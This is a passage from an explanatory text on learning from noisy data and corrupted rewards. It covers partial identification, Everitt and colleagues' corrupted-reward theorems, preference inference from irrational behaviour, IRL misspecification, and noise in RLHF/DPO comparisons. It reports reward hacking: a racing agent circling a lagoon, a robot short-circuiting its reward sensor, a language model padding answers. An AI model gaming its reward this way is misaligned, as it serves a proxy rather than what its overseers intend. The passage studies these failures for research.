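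Horowitz and Manski argue that reporting such an interval makes more sense than choosing a single estimate that the data cannot justify. They add that robust estimation methods always rely on some bound $\lambda$, whether or not their users state it. Using the interval means assuming this bound instead of a detailed model of the noise, but the bound must also come from outside the noisy data. A small trusted sample can supply it. If an expert checks 29 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% are wrong.

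### The law of decreasing credibility

In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) repeats a principle from 2003 that he calls the law of decreasing credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusions drawn from them. The example of the observed 60% share illustrates this for label noise.

| Assumption about the records | Possible true share of cats |
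|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| At most 10% wrong, in any way | 50% to 70% |
| At most 10% wrong, without regard to the true answer | 55.6% to 66.7% |
| Random flips at one rate of at most 10% | 60% to 62.5% |
| Random flips at a rate of exactly 10% | 62.5% |

Each row adds to the assumption in the row above. The range narrows because an added assumption can only exclude possible answers, but the company also has one more way to be wrong. Manski notes that richer data can ease this dilemma but not remove it. For instance, a trusted sample might justify moving from the first row to the second, but only if the expert is reliable.

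A wide interval may not show which decision is best. If up to 15% of the records might be wrong in any way, the true share of cats is between 45% and 75%. Suppose the company has to label all these animals and has no other information about them. Answering "cat" every time would be at most 10 percentage points less accurate than the best answer, and answering "dog" every time at most 50 points less accurate. Manski recommends *minimax regret*, which means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best one. Here that policy is to answer "cat" for a random five sixths of the animals and "dog" for the rest, which limits the shortfall to 8.3 points.

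## Corrupted rewards and unreliable human feedback

An *agent*, a program that learns how to act, can be misled by bad data just as a program that learns to sort pictures can. It may learn from a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing, or from people's behaviour and judgements, and any of these can be wrong. An agent's mistakes can also do more harm, because it chooses which situations it gets into. A classifier that is wrong about one picture in a thousand rarely makes a mistake, but an agent that overrates one situation in a thousand may seek out that situation and stay in it.

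### Rewards that may be wrong

In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. It found that it could collect a high score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it lost every race. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe such failures with a model in which the agent moves between *states* by choosing actions. Each state $s$ has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

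$$\tilde R(s)=C_s(R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ may be different in every state. In another of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. For the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1.

An agent's *regret* is the amount of true reward it misses over $t$ steps, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Let $\mathcal M$ be a set of environments and $\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,s_0,t)$ the largest regret of agent $\pi$ in any of them, starting from state $s_0$. The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that $\mathcal M$ allows every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every $\pi$, $s_0$ and $t$,

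$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,s_0,t)\;\geq\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi',s_0,t).$$

No agent can therefore reduce its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward is $1-R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C_s(1-x)$. The observed reward in the mirror image is $C_s(1-(1-R(s)))=C_s(R(s))$, as in the original, so the agent behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original, it collects $t-G$ in the mirror image.

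In the environment with the widest gap between the largest possible total, $M$, and the smallest, $m$, the agent's regret is $M-G$. In the mirror image, the largest possible total is $t-m$, so the agent's regret is $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so the larger is at least half of that. Since $M-m$ is also the regret of the worst possible agent, this proves the theorem. This is the same bound as before, half the disagreement, with total reward in place of classification error.

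Suppose the robot reads a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. The readings may be correct, or they may be exactly reversed. If the robot spends half its time in each room, it gets half the available reward either way, and no other plan has a better worst case.

### Limiting where the corruption can be

Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe from corruption and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They do not assume that observed rewards are always close to the true ones, because in all their examples the observed reward is high and the true reward is very low. To make the task easier, they also let the agent reach any state and stay there, and they assume that good states are common, with at most a share $\delta$ of the risky states having a true reward below $\delta$.

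Even this is not enough. Suppose ten risky rooms have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of them are corrupt. An agent that trusts its observations settles in the room that shows 1.0. But if corruption has swapped the observed rewards of the best and worst rooms, the agent gets 0.1 per step when it could have had 1.0. With $n$ risky rooms the loss per step is $1-1/n$, which is 0.999 for a thousand rooms, even though only two are corrupt.

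A Bayesian agent that knows its reward readings may be corrupted, and tries to maximise the *true* reward, does no better in the worst case. For almost any prior, it too settles on one state after seeing all the readings, and some admissible environment produces the same readings but gives that state the lowest true reward.

Everitt and colleagues recover a strong guarantee by changing what the agent can observe. Ordinarily it learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts an inflated reading. Suppose instead that the robot can ask somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. If at most $q$ states distort what the agent observes there, it can learn every true reward provided that each state's reward is observable either

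- from at least one safe state, or
- from more than $2q$ states.

In the latter case a majority vote is always right. With $q=2$ and five places to observe from, at most two reports are wrong and the other three agree. The Bayesian agent's average regret per step then falls to zero in the long run.

Stories about many kinds of situation might meet this condition, as might a supervisor who evaluates situations carefully while the agent is in the laboratory. Watching a supervisor act may not, because an action gives information mainly about the states that can follow it. The theorem also requires the distortion to depend on where the agent is rather than on what it is asking about. A supervisor who wrongly approves of standing in the shower violates this requirement, because they will give the same wrong answer whichever room the agent is in. Everitt and colleagues accept that human irrationality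 and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions.

An agent without such extra information can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation* in 2016. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and picks one of them at random. With a suitable $\delta$, and given the assumption that good states are common, its average regret per step is at most

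$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

for $n$ states. With one corrupt state in a thousand, the best threshold is about 0.97. Roughly 32 states reach it, so the agent picks the corrupt one about 3% of the time and otherwise gets at least 0.97. Its regret is at most 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the agents that pick a single favourite. If a tenth of the states are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.53. The method also needs many good states to choose from, so it helps little when the only ways to a high reward are rare ones.

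A later paper, *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), shows that the problem is also solvable if the corruption is "spiky" enough, which roughly means that corrupt rewards differ sharply from the rewards of nearby states. This result would not help with a sensor that fails gradually.

### Preferences and planning

People often cannot write down a reward for what they want, so researchers use *inverse reinforcement learning* to try to infer it from people's behaviour. This would be straightforward if people always chose the best action for their goals, but they make mistakes, many of them systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is the person's way of turning goals into actions, including every bias.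 The observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$. The planner corresponds to the noise process and the reward function to the target.

Their first theorem is that for every behaviour $\pi$ and every reward function $R$ there is a planner with $p(R)=\pi$. The proof uses the planner that ignores its reward function and always produces $\pi$. Without assumptions about the planner, any behaviour is therefore compatible with any preferences. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that an assistant that tries to serve those preferences can have at least half of the largest possible regret.

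In their poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand against Bob and can call or fold. She calls. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action.

Now suppose Alice makes mistakes, calling with strong and weak hands alike. Calling wins money with a strong hand and loses money with a weak one. For simplicity, assume folding is always worth the opposite of calling.

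| Explanation | Value of calling, strong hand | Value of calling, weak hand | How Alice chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants money, overrates weak hands | +1 | −1 | Better action with strong hands, worse one with weak hands |
| Wants to lose money | −1 | +1 | Worse action with strong hands, better one with weak hands |
| Likes calling | +1 | +1 | Always the better action |
| Dislikes calling | −1 | −1 | Always the worse action |
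| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Calls out of habit |

All five explanations predict that Alice will call every time, so watching more hands cannot show which one is correct. But an assistant about to play a weak hand for her needs to know, because it should fold if she wants money and call if she likes calling.

### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would pick the explanation at the top of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not select it when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation.

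Every explanation has to reproduce Alice's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. "Likes calling" comes close to this minimum because it only adds "the reward is 1 for whatever Alice does" and "choose the action with the highest reward" to that program. "Dislikes calling" and "wants nothing" need similarly short additions. The sensible explanation also has to specify which hands Alice overrates.

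This addition is small for one poker habit, but it would be very long for a whole person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for goods. A full account of a person's planning would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

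Even if we could exclude the three artificial explanations, we could not use simplicity to determine whether Alice wants to win money or lose it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds only two minus signs and leaves the behaviour unchanged. The original and reversed explanations are therefore about equally simple, as were a simple cat rule and its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the artificial explanations are close to the simplest possible, and that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, for any programming language in which the necessary additions are short. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, because they have no formal definition of "sensible" and so cannot prove it. The conjecture is plausible, and they support it with evidence about human biases and with the long failure to find a simple theory of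 rationality.

### Replies to the argument

If two physical theories predict the same results in every experiment, an engineer can use either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the two authors, accepts this for physics but not for preferences. We want to know preferences in order to act on them, and two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite actions.

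A more serious objection is that people work out each other's preferences all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must then share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions that do not come from observation. If we assume that Alice cares only about money, whether she wants to win it or lose it, only the top two explanations in the table remain. If we also assume that she plays strong hands well, only "wants money, overrates weak hands" remains. Both assumptions are reasonable, but no record of her calls could support either.

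Asking Alice would help only if we assume that she answers honestly and knows what she believes and wants. Her answers are also behaviour, and people describe their own values differently depending on things as trivial as the order of the questions. We could instead examine her thought process directly. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would still have to establish that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and this is much harder in a brain.

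Others have suggested measuring simplicity differently, for instance by counting running time or by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann show that suitable versions of the artificial explanations also do well on running time, and they argue that one could divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

The theorem therefore rules out learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone. Few practical methods attempt this, because most assume a particular planner from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, and they hope a few weak assumptions will be enough to learn preferences. A separate question is how much goes wrong when such an assumption is slightly false.

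### When the model of behaviour is wrong

The most common assumption after perfect rationality is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta Q(s,a)} .$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the best action. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly how far real behaviour can depart from such models before a learner with unlimited data draws wrong conclusions.

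If the learner only needs to know which ways of acting are best, the Boltzmann model gives the right answer for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. This condition is the counterpart of class-preserving noise, under which the correct label remained the most common one. Alice's play with weak hands violates the condition. If the learner needs to rank all ways of acting, the model can be wrong only about $\beta$. The assumption of perfect rationality tolerates no departure from it.

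None of the standard models tolerates an error in the *discount factor*, which measures how much less a person values a reward that comes one step later. Suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.95. It then cannot tell whether a person receives 950 points on entering a room and pays 1,000 on leaving it one step later, because

$$950-0.95\times1000=0$$

and the payments have no effect on her behaviour. If the true factor is 0.96, the same payments are worth $950-960=-10$. A learner that wrongly includes them in its estimate of her preferences will conclude that she should avoid the room, even if she has a small reason to go there. Larger payments produce a larger error, so the damage can be great however close the two factors are.

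In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that, in the worst case, a nearly correct discount factor does not lead to nearly correct preferences, as they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all ways of acting identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

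They also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful, for every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function. Someone who barely prefers tea might choose it 50.1% of the time, and someone who barely prefers coffee might choose tea 49.9% of the time. They behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences, so the distance between their reward functions is 1.

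This last example also shows a limit of the result, because the distance does not account for how strongly people care. Serving coffee to someone who hardly cares does little harm. The discount example is more worrying, though it needs large rewards that happen to cancel. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward functions the learner considers might avoid such cases. The true reward function must still be among those considered.

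### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better and train the model on the results. The usual noise assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each answer a reward, and if answer A has a reward $d$ points higher than answer B, a person prefers A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} .$$

People then choose the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 88% of the time when it is 2. The error rate approaches one half as the gap shrinks but always stays below one half, so with enough comparisons the majority is right about every pair.

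*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a training experiment in which noise of this kind changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The predicted scaling trend, which follows the square root of a logarithm, still appeared, although the fit was slightly looser than without noise. For each model size, the runs with and without noise used the same starting model, sequence of comparisons and evaluation data. The paper's theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels once there are enough comparisons.

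The Bradley–Terry model estimates how much better one answer is from how often labelers choose the worse one. Extra errors therefore distort the estimated gaps between answers even when they leave the order intact. The table shows the effect of flipping a random 20% of the labels after labeling, without the learner knowing.

| True gap | Prefer the better answer | After 20% random flips | Gap the learner infers |
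|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 79.6% | 1.36 |

This can lead the learner to make the wrong choice. Suppose one writing style beats the current one by 2 points on every question, and another beats it by 5 points on half the questions and equals it on the rest. The second style is better, with an average gain of 2.5 points compared with 2 for the first. But from the noisy labels, the learner infers average gains of 0.99 for the first style and 0.68 for the second, so it picks the first.

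If the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known, loss correction works here as it did for cats and dogs. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons without first estimating a separate reward function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected version of its loss as

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{A over B})-\varepsilon\,L(\text{B over A})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

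for a comparison in which the annotator preferred A. The same guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

The flip rate is rarely known, and a wrong guess can increase error. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several methods on simulated data, in which labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and a random share of them is then reversed. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to doubtful comparisons, had relative errors of 0.285, 0.398 and 0.612 at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, slightly lower than an older robust method's 0.289, 0.404 and 0.634. When no labels were flipped, three methods that assume a positive flip rate had errors of 0.250, 0.311 and 0.722, compared with 0.162 without that assumption.

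These flips did not depend on the content of the answers. With such flips and the simulation's normally distributed features, plain DPO already finds the right direction, meaning the relative weight of each quality of an answer. Robust methods can improve only the estimate of how strong the preferences are, so the simulation tests the easier half of the problem.

### Systematic errors in comparisons

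Randomising the order of answers can remove some systematic errors. Suppose an annotator favours whichever answer comes first, and so errs 10% of the time when the better answer is first and 30% of the time when it is second. If the order is random, the error rate is 20% whichever answer is better. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, for comparisons, unequal flip rates for "first is better" and "second is better" have the same effect as a single flip rate. Class labels lack this advantage because two classes, such as cats and dogs, cannot be swapped the way the order of two answers can.

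Changing the order of the answers does not remove a bias towards longer ones, because each answer keeps its length. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a noise model that allows for errors from such a bias. Like the class-conditional model for cats and dogs, it has one flip rate for each correct label, but both rates may also depend on the pair of answers.

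Suppose response A is short and accurate, and response B says the same with a page of padding. On reflection, 80% of people would prefer A, but half of that 80% choose B because it looks more thorough, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. Only $0.5\times0.8=40\%$ of the labels then favour A. The labels would look the same if only 40% of people preferred A and everyone answered correctly. The paper acknowledges that the true and observed preference probabilities are both usually unknown, so its method starts from an assumed form for the weights it gives to comparisons and adjusts them in training.

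Correcting for random flips makes this error worse. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the learner converts the observed 40% into $(0.4-0.2)/0.6=33\%$ and infers a stronger preference for padding. Data from more annotators with the same habit would strengthen the evidence for this wrong conclusion.

The harm can also be out of proportion to the number of misjudged pairs. If padding decides only one comparison in twenty, a classifier trained to predict the better answer is wrong about at most those 5%. But a language model trained to produce high-scoring answers can pad every answer, just as the boat spent the whole race in the lagoon.
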